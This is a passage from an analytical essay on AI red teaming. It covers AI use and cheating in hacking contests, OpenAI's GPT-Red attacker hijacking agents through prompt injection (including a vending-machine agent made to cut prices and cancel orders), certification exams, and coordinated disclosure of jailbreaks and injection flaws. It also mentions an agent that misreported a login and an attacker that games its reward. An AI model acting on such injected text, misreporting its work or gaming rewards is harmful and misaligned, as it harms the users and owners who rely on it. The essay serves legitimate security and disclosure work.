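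Jammy, who has competed for several years, uses AI extensively. He had meant to learn cryptography but didn't bother once he found that the model could do it all. Hani, who designs challenges, compares banning AI to banning calculators, but he worries that younger players are skipping the dull hours it takes to understand a system deeply. Experienced players have told organisers that they won't compete unless AI is banned.

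AI can also keep a beginner going. At a 2026 contest called Break The Syntax, an occasional player got stuck on an unfamiliar kind of problem. An AI assistant told them what kind it was and which approach to read about, without giving them the flag. In another challenge, on ship tracking, the assistant worked out a convincing but wrong route. The player found the mistake by checking the coordinates by hand, which was the most instructive part.

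Macaulay and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether AI's benefit to newcomers outweighs the loss of hard practice, and their anecdotes can't settle the question. Using AI to get through a difficult hour may lead a player to practise for many more, but a player who uses it to skip to the flag has no reason to keep practising.

### What organisers have tried

These are the main responses that Macaulay and colleagues describe.

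| Response | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised final without AI | The UK Cyber Team's final used locked-down laptops with no copy and paste | One competitor still reached an AI feature through a search tool, and organisers caught them |
| Separate scoreboard for people without AI | KalmarCTF | It offered no prizes, so players had little reason to enter |
| AI allowed as help, but not to solve a challenge outright | DEF CON's 2026 qualifier | Players described their own use as no-AI, low-AI or human-led |
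| Traps for agents | Silly CTF published a flag with a warning that anyone who submitted it would be banned | It worked on agents, but only until people knew the trick |
| Limited AI, with checks afterwards | RitzSec | Organisers banned about 100 teams |
| No policy | DiceCTF | Serious competitors effectively had to use AI |

RitzSec is the most useful example because it was online, where nobody can watch the players. Teams that wanted a prize had to submit write-ups, and the organisers interviewed the top teams about the hardest challenges. The organisers also looked for flags that an AI had invented, which people almost never submit. They used suspiciously fast solves only to decide where to look, since a skilled human can be fast too.

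Requiring a write-up works as long as writing a convincing one is harder than getting the flag. But AI can draft a write-up, so the interview is probably the stronger check.

### Why cheating pays online

A player deciding whether to break a ban on AI has to weigh the prize against the chance of getting caught. Suppose the prize is worth 1,000 and the penalty costs the player 2,000 in lost reputation and future contests. Suppose also that a cheat who isn't caught always wins. If p is the probability of getting caught, the average gain from cheating is

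(1 − p) × 1,000 − p × 2,000.

In an online qualifier, p might be 5 per cent, so the cheat gains 0.95 × 1,000 − 0.05 × 2,000 = 850 on average. In a supervised room with the same rule and penalty, p might be 60 per cent, so the same player loses 800 on average (0.4 × 1,000 − 0.6 × 2,000 = −800).

Cheating stops being profitable on average once the chance of detection reaches one in three. An organiser who could catch only 5 per cent of cheats would need a penalty of 19,000 to remove the expected profit, which is more than most contests could impose. Interviews are more practical. If they raised the chance of detection to 40 per cent, a cheat would lose 200 on average.

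The sum leaves out what the player could win honestly. A player with a 50% chance of winning without AI already expects 500, so cheating online adds only 350. But if other teams cheat, the player's chance of winning honestly falls, and cheating becomes more tempting. Even a few undetected cheaters could therefore push players who would rather be honest into using AI.

This matters most in online qualifiers, because they often decide who gets to the supervised final. A strong player who obeys the rules may be eliminated before the final, where the rules can be enforced.

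### A contest has to declare its purpose

Macaulay and colleagues think players keep having the same argument because nobody has said what the contests are for. Using an agent makes sense if the contest is a race to find flags, but it defeats the purpose if the contest is meant to test human skill. They want organisers to state the purpose first, then choose rules that suit it.

A contest meant for learning could have a division that allows AI, with challenges that use it as a tutor. A contest meant to rank people should restrict AI, make players declare what they used, design challenges to resist it and investigate suspicious results. Most contests try to do both, so they would need separate divisions, with real prizes in each and clear rules about which is which. The researchers also suggest that sponsors pay only for contests that state a policy on AI, and that players adopt a code of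 conduct that includes disclosing their use of AI afterwards. Contests between fully automatic systems avoid the problem because everyone knows they test the machines.

This advice is sensible, but it does not solve the hardest case, which is an online contest that says it ranks human skill but has no good way to measure it. Macaulay and colleagues admit that watching players' behaviour can't yet reliably distinguish a skilled person from an AI, and that people trained in hacking are unusually good at evading such checks.

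It is also unclear what employers should want a ranking to measure, and professional exams have much the same difficulty. A company whose testers will use agents every day may prefer the person who does best with an agent to the one who does best without. It would still want that person to notice when the agent was wrong, so a good selection contest might include rounds with and without agents.

AI red-teaming contests can also serve to supply developers with attacks. A developer who wants to fix a model has no reason to care whether a person or a program wrote the text that broke it. But Gray Swan also uses the Arena to find people to hire, and who wrote an attack matters a great deal for hiring. If players there increasingly use AI to write their attacks, the contests could still expose flaws in models but become a less reliable way to find testers.

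### OpenAI's automated attacker

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models (*GPT‑Red*, 2026). It practises against a group of them. GPT-Red might control part of a web page or the body of an email, and it earns a reward if the text it puts there makes the other model do something harmful. The defending models earn one for resisting and finishing their original task. As they improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI says the training used as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of this kind.

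OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of the indirect prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran in late 2025. GPT-Red and human red teamers separately attacked GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, in scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 per cent of the scenarios, and the humans found one in 13 per cent.

That is a large difference, and it concerns the kind of attack that current contests reward. But the comparison comes from OpenAI, which built the attacker and does not say how many attempts or how much time each side had. An automated attacker can try thousands of variations, while a person gets tired after fifty. This is an advantage in practice, but it makes the result a poor measure of who has better ideas. The scenarios also specified the target and the forbidden action in advance.

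GPT-Red also beat a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. As before, people had set the goals.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, and only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attacks now succeed against that model. This shows that the training worked against GPT-Red, but it is weaker evidence that the model can resist people or other programs that attack differently. OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside testers, and in September it still listed "internal and external jailbreak testing" among its reasons for calling GPT-6 Astra harder to break.

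### What is left for human testers?

There is much less reason than there used to be to think that people are better than AI at finding new kinds of failure. An early version of GPT-Red found a new class of attack that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95 per cent of the time, and OpenAI updated its Atlas browser agent after automated testing found another new class of attack. Human players in the late-2025 contest often succeeded many times with the same few ideas. On problems with a clear goal, it would be rash to assume that people are more original than AI.

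Finding a new way to reach a known goal is different from noticing that a goal is missing. At DEF CON in 2024, Shea-Blymyer thought of testing legal advice although the model card didn't mention it. Software can also help find missing goals. OpenAI has described using a model to generate specific requests for an attacker to try, such as how to steal a car, but in that example the researchers had already chosen to look for illicit advice. Feffer and colleagues' experiment showed how much that choice matters, and an automated test that starts from a bad list of harms will have the same gaps, even if it is faster and cheaper.

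A better model could presumably write a better list. People would still have some advantage on questions that can't be answered from any text the model has been given, such as how staff at a particular hospital use its chatbot, or what has started to count as an insult in a particular town.

Programs can do only part of the work of judging harm. Human judges are slow, and a language model can at least read answers in languages they don't know. A program can also check whether an agent has sent out a customer list it must never share. But somebody has to set the standard for medical advice or a local stereotype, and if the developer uses the same rules to train the model and grade the test, anything those rules leave out is likely to go unnoticed in both training and testing. The cheating that Kouremetis found is another reason to have people check the results. An automated attacker learns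 to do whatever earns the reward, which may not be what its makers meant by a failure.

AI also can't take responsibility for deciding how many mistakes are acceptable. A model can estimate how often an airline's chatbot gives customers the wrong policy, but the airline has to decide how many such mistakes it will accept, and a tribunal may later disagree. This is a reason to have people in charge of testing, but it would not by itself create many jobs for testers.

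A test's independence depends on who controls it, so independence is not in itself a reason to keep human testers, though it is often given as one. An outside organisation could run its own automated attacker, and a person on the developer's payroll is not independent. But OpenAI keeps GPT-Red to itself so that criminals can't use it, and few independent testers could afford the computing power to train a rival, so for now they may have to rely more on skilled people.

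Contests and human testers can still find important flaws. When the UK AI Security Institute examined GPT-5.5, its researchers took six hours to develop a single jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had provided, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

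## Should AI red teamers be certified, and what would a certificate prove?

Professional exams for AI red teamers should be optional, because it is too early to require them. Passing one of the practical exams that opened in 2026 is decent evidence that someone can break into a product that uses AI, but much weaker evidence that they can do the rest of the job. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who pass do better work than people who fail.

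### How security testers got their credentials

Professional exams in computer security are older than hacking contests. A consortium called ISC2 formed in 1989 to create a certification that wasn't tied to any one company's products. It produced the CISSP, a multiple-choice exam on general security. A practitioner named Baig told Dark Reading that anyone with a good memory could pass by learning the study materials, though the exam was hardly easy, with 250 questions over at least six hours at the time. Baig had also met people without certificates who knew more than some certificate holders.

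The Certified Ethical Hacker (CEH) exam, from the training company EC-Council, deals more directly with breaking into systems. In comments posted by the security testing firm NetSPI, several managers call the CEH useful for passing a personnel department's screening or qualifying for government contracts. One added that it doesn't necessarily mean "you are ready to do the job".

OffSec, another training company, makes candidates for its OSCP certification attack real machines. They get 23 hours and 45 minutes to break into several computers on a private network, under remote supervision, and another 24 hours to submit a report, according to Pentest Notes' *OSCP Preparation*, which reproduces the exam guide. The exam is much like a hacking contest played alone. Candidates must first enrol in OffSec's own course, as Coursera notes, so the company earns money from both teaching and testing.

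CREST, an international non-profit, accredits cybersecurity firms. Its reviewers look at how a firm delivers its services, protects its own systems, trains its staff and governs itself, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *CREST introduces a staged pathway for advancement to globally-recognised CREST cybersecurity accreditation*. A client can hire an accredited firm without having to judge each tester's skill, but the accreditation doesn't show how good any particular tester is.

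*What Skills Do Cyber Security Professionals Need?* (2025) analysed 12,161 job advertisements and identified 13 certifications that matter for security jobs. This is good evidence that employers want these credentials, but they may ask for them because it reduces the number of applications to review, whether or not it helps them hire better staff.

### What an AI red teamer can earn in 2026

OffSec's exam is the most demanding of the new exams that have published detailed rules. OffSec scheduled its AI red-teaming course to launch on 31 March 2026, and the earliest exam date was 15 July. Candidates have 24 hours to attack a simulated company network that uses AI, then another 24 to submit a report.

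OffSec describes a network of ten machines. Six lie along two separate routes to the computer that controls everyone's logins. Either route also leads to a machine with an AI weakness. The last two machines have no planted weakness and are worth no points. Including them is a good idea because contests rarely make players test a system that turns out to be sound.

A machine with an AI weakness is worth 15 points, a machine with an ordinary weakness is worth 10, and the login controller is worth 5. For the total to reach 100, five machines must have AI weaknesses (75 points) and two must have ordinary ones (20 points). The pass mark is 75. A good hacker who could not break any of the AI targets would score at most 25. Someone who could break only the AI targets could in theory pass with exactly 75, but would probably be stopped by an ordinary machine they had to break first to reach one of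 them.

The candidate's report also counts. A competent reader must be able to repeat every attack by copying the commands, and candidates who forget a screenshot can't send it later. The report tests one of the skills that automatically scored contests leave out, although a client would also want to know which weakness to fix first.

EC-Council's exam, the COASP, is closer to the older multiple-choice model. EC-Council gives its launch date as 15 March 2026. The exam lasts six hours, and EC-Council's *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP) Exam Blueprint* lists 65 multiple-choice questions and five practical ones. Candidates need either two years' experience in information security or EC-Council's official training.

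Published pass marks and entry requirements can vary by source. EC-Council's *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP)* gives a pass mark of 60 to 85 per cent, depending on the difficulty of a candidate's question set, while *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional*, on the company's training site, gives 70 to 80 per cent. *Advanced AI Red Teaming Training*, from the reseller Applied Technology Academy, lists three years of offensive security experience for OffSec's course, but OffSec itself asks only for solid security fundamentals and basic familiarity with AI.

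Hack The Box, which co-organised the 2025 contest with 11 AI challenges, launched an AI Red Teamer course with Google in January 2025, according to Hack The Box (2025). It added an exam, the COAE, on 2 April 2026. Hack The Box's *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026) describes a seven-day practical test in a simulated company. The test covers attacks on finished products and other attacks such as data poisoning, which means planting bad examples in the material a model learns from. Candidates must also write a commercial-quality report.

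Gray Swan's credentials come from its contests. In 2025 Gray Swan said its weekly challenges were not "a course or a certification", though McDermott, in *Proving Ground*, promised players "real credentials" for taking part. Since October 2026 the Arena has also given certificates to people who finish its training.

| Credential | How people earn it | Who profits |
|---|---|---|
| OSAI+ | 24-hour practical exam, then a report | OffSec sells the course and exam together from $1,749, and also sells retakes |
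| COASP | Six-hour exam, mostly multiple choice | EC-Council charges a $100 application fee, and its partners sell training and exam vouchers |
| COAE | Seven-day practical exam and a report | Hack The Box sells the course and exam through an annual subscription |
| Gray Swan's training certificates | Finishing the training on the Arena | Gray Swan gets more skilled players for the testing it sells to AI developers |

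The OffSec price comes from OffSec's *AI-300*. A commercial interest is a reason to discount the advertising, though it doesn't make an exam bad. EC-Council calls the COASP "the only credential built for offensive AI security work", which is untrue. Learn Prompting, whose course leader created the AI hacking contest HackAPrompt, says its badge will show recruiters that the holder is in "the top 1%" of experts. No exam can guarantee that, because it depends on how many other people pass.

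These exams are better at testing security skills than judgement about harm. Every point in OffSec's exam comes from breaking into a machine. EC-Council's exam includes testing for bias, but only as one of eight topics in an area that has four multiple-choice questions and is worth 8 per cent of the marks. Someone could pass OffSec's exam without being able to spot the kind of gap in a model card that Shea-Blymyer found at DEF CON, and might miss the Air Canada chatbot's mistake.

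### How much should a pass count for?

Suppose 1,000 people take an exam, and 300 of them are competent. Ninety per cent of the competent candidates pass, and so do 10 per cent of the rest. That makes 270 competent holders and 70 who are not competent, so 79 per cent of holders can do the job. In general,

share of holders who are competent = (c × s) ÷ (c × s + (1 − c) × f),

where c is the share of candidates who are competent, s is the competent candidates' pass rate and f is everyone else's.

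Suppose an AI assistant raises the pass rate of the 700 weaker candidates to 50 per cent, while the competent ones do no better than before. Then 350 candidates who are not competent would pass, along with the same 270 who are. An employer would still do better to pick a certificate holder than a random candidate, but only 44 per cent of holders could do the job.

Retakes can make a certificate similarly less informative, even without AI. If everyone who fails may try twice more, and each attempt is independent, 27 per cent of the weaker candidates eventually pass, along with almost all the competent ones. The share of certificate holders who are competent falls from 79 to 61 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, since people study between them and some of the weaker candidates become competent. Still, an issuer that sells retakes earns money from something that can make its certificate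 less informative. It could help employers by printing the number of attempts on the certificate.

The share of certificate holders who are competent also depends on who takes the exam. If 600 of the 1,000 candidates had been competent, 93 per cent of those who passed the same exam would have been competent. A certificate can therefore gain a good reputation largely because competent people take the exam, much as a contest can seem to lead people into security careers because its players were already heading there.

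An unsupervised multiple-choice exam now proves very little about the person who took it, because they could have used AI to answer the questions. *CyberCertBench* (2026) tested language models on certification questions and found that the best met or exceeded the usual 80 per cent pass mark on Cisco's networking material. They did far worse on a specialised standard for industrial equipment, but the models named in the paper, such as GPT-5, are no longer the best available.

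OffSec treats a chatbot's help as similar to help from another person and bans it from nearly all its exams. It says the OSCP is meant to test skill in finding and exploiting weaknesses, "not in automating the process". But its AI red-teaming exam allows any AI tool, and OffSec warns that candidates who don't use one will probably find the exam extremely hard. OffSec's *Introducing OSAI* (2026) still advertises this exam by appealing to the "irreplaceable value of human expertise".

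Allowing AI in the exam is defensible because working testers use it, but it also changes what counts as competent. If someone can reliably do the job with an agent's help, then passing with that help is not a false result, and the 44 per cent figure is too pessimistic. The figure applies to people who can pass an exam with AI but can't do the job with it, where the client may forbid outside AI tools or the agent may report a break-in that never happened.

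*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that wrongly reported logging in with a default password. The agent relied on the server's "200 OK" reply, the standard code for a successful request, but the server had only sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once.

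An examiner could test for this by interviewing candidates about their reports, asking why an attack worked or what they would have tried next. Organisers of the RitzSec hacking contest interviewed their top teams for much the same reason. OffSec supervises its exam by video but plans no routine interview, and emails candidates only in the "unlikely event" that it needs clarification. Interviews would cost more, but candidates already pay $1,749 and might reasonably expect one.

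### Does passing predict good work?

There seems to be no published study of whether the OSCP or any of the new AI exams predicts how well people test systems at work. Researchers also haven't agreed on whether security certificates in general improve job performance.

The evidence that supporters offer for certification is mostly opinions and pay figures. A 2018 NIST fact sheet cites a survey in which 94 per cent of respondents thought their certified colleagues added more value than the certification cost. It also puts the pay gap between certified and uncertified IT staff at nearly $8,400, or 11.7 per cent. But certified staff may earn more because they have more experience or work for richer companies, and a manager who has just paid for a certificate is not a neutral judge of its value.

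Lin and colleagues came closer to measuring performance, although they set out to compare people with AI agents, not test certificates. They paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. They scored each finding on how hard it was to discover and exploit and how much damage it could do. The professionals' totals ranged from 25.4 to 111.4. One who listed no certificates scored 90, while another who held the OSCP scored 65. Two people are too few to show whether certificates predict performance, and Lin and colleagues say their sample was too small for proper statistical tests.

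Their method would suit a study of certificates, though. Researchers could give an exam to 200 working testers and withhold the results from their employers. Six months later, all 200 would test copies of the same system, and assessors who did not know the exam results would score their reports. If the exam measures skill, the people who passed should find more serious weaknesses, make fewer false reports and explain their findings better. The researchers would also need to record each tester's years of experience and contest results, because a certificate that costs $1,749 is useful to an employer only if it adds to what a CV already shows.

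Studying only people whom employers have hired would be cheaper but misleading. If employers turn away everyone who fails an exam, nobody finds out how those people would have done in the job. The exam could look useless because all the remaining staff had passed it, or excellent because employers also chose people with more experience.

### Is AI red teaming ready to become a profession?

The US Department of Homeland Security once asked experts a similar question about security as a whole. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013), is still useful. It recommends professionalising an occupation only when the work is well defined and stable, the people doing it have shortcomings that professionalisation could fix, and the benefits exceed the costs.

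The report distinguishes strictly between certificates, certifications and licences. A certificate usually shows that someone learned the content of a course, and it lasts for life. A certification should be based on a study of what predicts success in a job. It should also expire, and the issuer should be able to revoke it for unethical conduct. A licence goes further, because the government forbids people to practise without one. Everyone who passes OffSec's exam gets both the OSAI, which never expires, like a certificate, and the OSAI+, which lapses after three years unless the holder completes further training. The OSAI+ is closer to a certification, but OffSec doesn't appear to have published a study linking its exam to success in the job, so it probably doesn't fully meet the report's definition.

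AI red teaming is not a stable field. Gray Swan's contests moved from chatbots to agents within a year, so an exam written for chatbots would soon have been out of date. The National Research Council's committee calls this obsolescence. It also worries about "ossification", when people stop learning anything the exam doesn't cover. Its remedy is to test fundamentals and retest people regularly. For AI red teamers, these fundamentals might include tracing what data an agent can reach, working out how often a model fails and writing a report that someone else can reproduce.

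The boundaries of the job are unclear because people still use "AI red teaming" for several different activities. In 2013, the committee considered security too varied for a single set of requirements, and AI red teaming includes much of security plus several other fields. There is no settled career ladder beyond the one Gray Swan offers.

There is also little evidence that current testers are failing. Nick Benson, the chief executive of CREST, told Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* that clients of CREST's members wanted more information about credentials for testing AI. This shows that clients find it hard to judge testers, not that the testers are bad. The two problems may well occur together, though, because clients who can't tell good work from bad can't reward the good.

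The committee found a compelling case for certification in only one speciality, digital forensics for use in court. The work was narrow, and law and procedure already defined much of it. Even there, two government bodies disagreed about certification. One wanted all its experts certified so that courts would believe them, while the other discouraged it because a capable expert might fail an exam and the opposing lawyer could use that failure against them.

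The nearest equivalent in AI red teaming is probably testing whether an agent can take actions that its owner has forbidden. The task is fairly narrow and a program can often check the result, so certifying people for it would make more sense than certifying them for AI red teaming in general.

### The case for and against a licence

The best argument for licensing AI red teamers is that bad testing can hurt people who never chose the tester. A hospital might buy a chatbot because a consultant said it was safe, and the patients would have no say. A licence would set a minimum standard, make it easier to hold a negligent consultant liable, and let a regulator punish bad testing by revoking the licence.

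No one knows enough to set the standard. A licensed civil engineer can say with some certainty that a bridge will stand under stated conditions. In 2013 the committee thought security had no equivalent knowledge, partly because it faces human opponents who adapt, and concluded that licensing was premature. AI systems face the same kind of opponents, and a model's answers also vary from one try to the next. A tester who found nothing wrong with the hospital's chatbot therefore could not promise that patients would have no problems with it. A licence might lead people to trust the tester's findings more than they should.

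Licensing would also exclude people who have proved useful. The Melbourne lawyer who led the original Arena would have needed permission to start. A nurse who spent an evening checking a chatbot's advice on drug doses might need it too, unless the law exempted amateurs, and then it would be hard to say whom the law covered. Criminals would carry on without licences. Software engineers have argued about licensing for decades, and in 2013 Texas was the only US state that recognised professional software engineers.

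Even voluntary exams can shut people out if enough employers insist on them. The committee said professionalisation can act as a magnet, drawing people in by making a career visible, and as a funnel, keeping them out through cost and delay. Some of the best security specialists taught themselves, and an employer who screens by certificate may never see their applications. The price matters most to people who pay for their own training, as several of the people Fulton and colleagues interviewed did. The committee suggested encouraging credentials without requiring them, which seems right for AI red teaming too.

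### Other ways to judge a tester

A portfolio of published findings requires no fee and can include work that no exam covers, such as spotting an insult in a regional dialect. Its main weaknesses are that AI can now write a persuasive report and that clients often keep the most serious findings confidential. An employer can address the problem of AI-written reports by asking the applicant to explain one finding in person.

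Contest records show what someone has done against current models over months instead of on one day. Gray Swan has used them to hire from among its own players. But the company controls the records and also sells the players' work. Its *Test Safety at Scale* presents the Arena to AI developers as a way to find weaknesses that their own staff miss. A player who wants to work elsewhere has to hope that other employers understand the rankings, and those employers have to allow for the possibility that an AI system wrote some of the player's attacks.

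Supervised work is probably the best evidence, because it is the job itself. A junior tester could spend three months on real projects while an experienced colleague checked their findings, severity judgements and dealings with the client. Supervised work also suits a nurse or a lawyer who knows a subject well but needs to learn how to test. But somebody has to pay for both people's time, and a young field has few experienced testers to spare.

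Accrediting firms leaves room for self-taught testers, since an accredited firm can hire them and take responsibility for their work. CREST started two easily confused schemes in the summer of 2026. The July scheme is for firms that use AI in their own testing, and a firm can qualify without ever having tested an AI system. In announcing it on 28 July, Simpson (2026) reported that 69 per cent of penetration testing providers already used AI this way, and that 85 per cent expected clients to demand more openness about it. CREST added rules on how a firm governs its use of AI and on using AI to break into clients' systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists the first ten firms to qualify.

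The August scheme is for firms that test clients' AI systems. Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, reported its launch on 25 August. CREST assesses a firm's expertise, methods and tools, how the firm evaluates risks specific to AI, and whether it has enough evidence for its conclusions. The tests must cover the whole system, including the model's data sources, its memory and the tools it can use, so an accredited firm should notice if a shopkeeper's email agent has permission to send out the customer list. A buyer who wants a chatbot or an agent tested needs a firm with the August accreditation.

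CREST is a non-profit, but its members sell security testing and asked for the new standard. One member told Compare the Cloud that the standard would "reward credible providers" and set stricter requirements. Stricter requirements may protect clients from incompetent firms, but they also protect established firms from new competitors.

Firms that apply for the August scheme must already hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing or apply for it at the same time. That requirement makes sense for testing AI agents, but it would exclude a small company of doctors who check medical chatbots for dangerous advice, unless they also learned to break into networks. CREST could let such specialists apply jointly with a security firm, with each responsible for the part of the test it understands.

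## Whom should a tester tell about a flaw, and when should it be published?

A tester who finds a flaw in an AI product should usually tell the company that runs the product first, and then any other company whose product shares the flaw. The public should learn fairly soon that the flaw exists and how often it occurs, but the exact text of a working attack can often be published later. This is close to coordinated disclosure, the custom in computer security. That custom suits AI agents fairly well but suits jailbreaks badly, because developers often can't fix jailbreaks and may not accept reports of them.

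### How security arrived at deadlines

In the early 1990s, someone who found a weakness in a program was supposed to tell its maker, or the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon, and keep quiet. Software companies liked this because a weakness nobody had heard of cost them little. Researchers complained that companies failed to act on their reports, while criminals who had found the same weaknesses could keep using them.

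Researchers began posting everything on the Bugtraq mailing list instead, a practice known as "full disclosure". This let administrators protect themselves, for example by switching off the faulty program, and put pressure on the maker to repair it. But attackers could read the list too. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy".

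Deadlines were a compromise in which the researcher tells the company about the flaw privately and names a date on which they will publish it, whether or not the company has released a patch (an update that fixes the flaw). CERT/CC adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000. Project Zero, a team that Google set up in 2014 to find flaws in its own and other companies' software, made 90 days the best-known deadline.

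Suppose fixing a flaw would cost a company $200,000 in staff time, and news of the unfixed flaw would cost it $1 million in lost customers. If the researcher who found the flaw will stay silent indefinitely, the company saves money by doing nothing. Any attack would mostly hurt its customers, who don't know they are at risk. Once the researcher sets a date for publishing the flaw, the company's cheapest choice is to fix it before then.

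A threat to publish a flaw by a deadline works only if the company believes it. In January 2015 Google's Project Zero published a Windows weakness two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. That made the deadline credible, but it also left Windows users exposed for two days. Google soon added a 14-day grace period for companies that had a patch nearly ready. In 2021 it began waiting 30 days after a timely patch before publishing the technical details, so that people had time to install the patch.

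There is some evidence that disclosure makes companies fix flaws faster. Longpre and colleagues cite research in which Arora and others found that disclosure greatly sped up the release of patches.

Other institutions now support the custom. CERT/CC acts as a go-between when a company ignores a researcher or a weakness affects many companies. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014, sets out how a company should receive reports and warn its customers. Bug bounties pay people who find flaws, usually on condition that they stay quiet until the company agrees to publication. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act now requires software makers to have a process for coordinated disclosure.

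Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) could draw on about 30 years of experience with disclosure in computer security when they proposed an equivalent for AI in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. But disclosure works in security because somebody owns the faulty product, can repair it and can reproduce the fault to check the repair. It also depends on publication helping defenders more than attackers, and none of these conditions is certain to hold for AI flaws.

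### Who owns the flaw?

If a shopkeeper's email agent sends a customer list to a stranger, four companies might be involved. One trained the model, another built the agent, a third runs the mailbox, and the shop gave the agent its permissions. The model's developer could train it to ignore instructions in incoming messages, and the agent's developer could make it ask before sending a file to a new address. A tester may not know whose model the agent uses.

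Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 48 per cent of companies that provide models had a policy covering AI flaws, compared with 17 per cent of the others. They suggest that companies that build on someone else's model should either pass relevant reports to its maker or tell testers which model they use and where to report problems with it. Until companies do this, a tester should probably first tell the company that sells the agent, since it can change its permissions at once and knows who its suppliers are.

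Different models can also share a flaw. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, some general strategies for hijacking agents worked on several families of models, so a tester who told only one developer would have left the others exposed. Security has the same problem when many products contain the same faulty component, but those products are fairly easy to list.

It is much harder to tell which models share a jailbreak. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared small models trained separately on the same kind of data, and found that a jailbreak that worked on one did not necessarily work on another. These models had at most about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so the result may not hold for the far larger models that companies sell. Still, it gives testers a reason to try an attack on several models before announcing that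 it works on all of them, and to test again whenever a developer retrains a model.

### What if nobody can repair it?

A programmer could fix the bakery website with a few lines of code, but many AI flaws have no such fix. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* gives the example of images altered slightly to fool an image classifier. Researchers have studied these attacks for more than a decade and made little progress in stopping them.

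Security also has a few flaws like this. Spectre is a family of weaknesses in the design of modern processors, and engineers can't remove it entirely from chips that people already own. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic, is insecure by design but too widely used to replace. In both cases engineers block the attacks they know about, make new ones harder and add other defences around the weak part.

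Sinha and colleagues want AI testers to distinguish between a type of weakness and a single instance of it, as security professionals already do with two public catalogues. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake, such as failing to check whether a user is allowed to see a record. In the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE), each case of a mistake in a particular product has its own number. The bakery's error would be one instance of a very old type of weakness.

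For AI, indirect prompt injection would be a class of flaw that stays open for years. An instance would be one kind of message that makes one version of the email agent send out the customer list. The developer can block that instance, tell the tester and close the report without claiming to have solved the whole problem. Sinha and colleagues also expect some AI flaws to need longer disclosure timelines and coordination among more people.

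A deadline is more useful when the tester sets it for reducing the harm instead of for a complete repair. No developer could end prompt injection in 90 days, so a deadline for that would change nothing. But a tester can reasonably give a developer 90 days to block one route, restrict what the agent may send or at least warn customers.

It is less clear when a variation on an attack counts as a new flaw. If a developer blocks an attack and the tester gets it working again by rewording a sentence, the tester may think the repair failed, while the developer may see a new attack and expect another 90 days to fix it. A workable rule might be that a repair counts only if it also stops simple variations, which the tester could supply with the report.

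Open models, which anyone can download, are the hardest case. The maker can release a safer version but can't recall the copies people already have, so some of those copies will still have the flaw no matter how long the tester waits to publish it.

### Faults that come and go

Developers may also reject a report because they can't reproduce the problem. OpenAI's bounty for safety problems, launched in March 2026, covers hidden text that hijacks someone's agent, but only if the attack works at least 50 per cent of the time (OpenAI, 2026).

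A threshold saves the company from investigating every oddity, but this one is high. If a message hijacks the shopkeeper's agent on 20 per cent of tries, a criminal who sends it to 1,000 shops that use the agent would expect to get 200 customer lists. The tester who found it could not claim the bounty under that rule. Even a developer who wanted to help might miss the problem. If an engineer tries the message three times, the chance that it never works is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent.

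Severity should depend on the harm an attacker could do by repeating the attack, so a lower threshold would make sense when the attack is easy to repeat. The tester can help by reporting how many tries they made and how many succeeded.

The report should also record which version of the model the tester used and how the tester reached it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether someone used a model through its website, through a programming interface or inside another company's product. Most reporting forms have a specific field only for the model's name. A company can also change a model on its own servers without telling users, so a flaw found on Monday may be gone by Friday, and the tester may never learn whether the developer repaired it or an unrelated update hid it.

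### Many reports have nowhere to go

Of the 264 companies that Piao and colleagues studied, 36 per cent had no public way to report a vulnerability, not even an email address. Only 18 per cent mentioned AI flaws in their policies, and those companies were much more interested in hearing about some flaws than others.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
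| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Stealing a model by querying it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Made-up facts | 1 | 6 |

Companies mostly accept reports of flaws that a security engineer would recognise and exclude those that require a judgement about harm. The numbers are small, and a company may still accept a report of a kind its policy doesn't mention. For example, Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, patched a prompt injection although its policy didn't mention AI flaws.

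The companies gave several reasons for excluding jailbreaks. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who wrote it, and that preventing jailbreaks completely might be impossible. Meta excluded problems that people can't reproduce consistently. OpenAI argued that flaws in a model's behaviour don't suit a bounty because nobody can fix them directly.

Google's first argument is reasonable when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing at them, but much weaker when the user is trying to get help with a weapon, since the victims would be other people. A developer has good reason not to promise a difficult repair, but it should still collect reports because it can use them to see which problems are getting worse.

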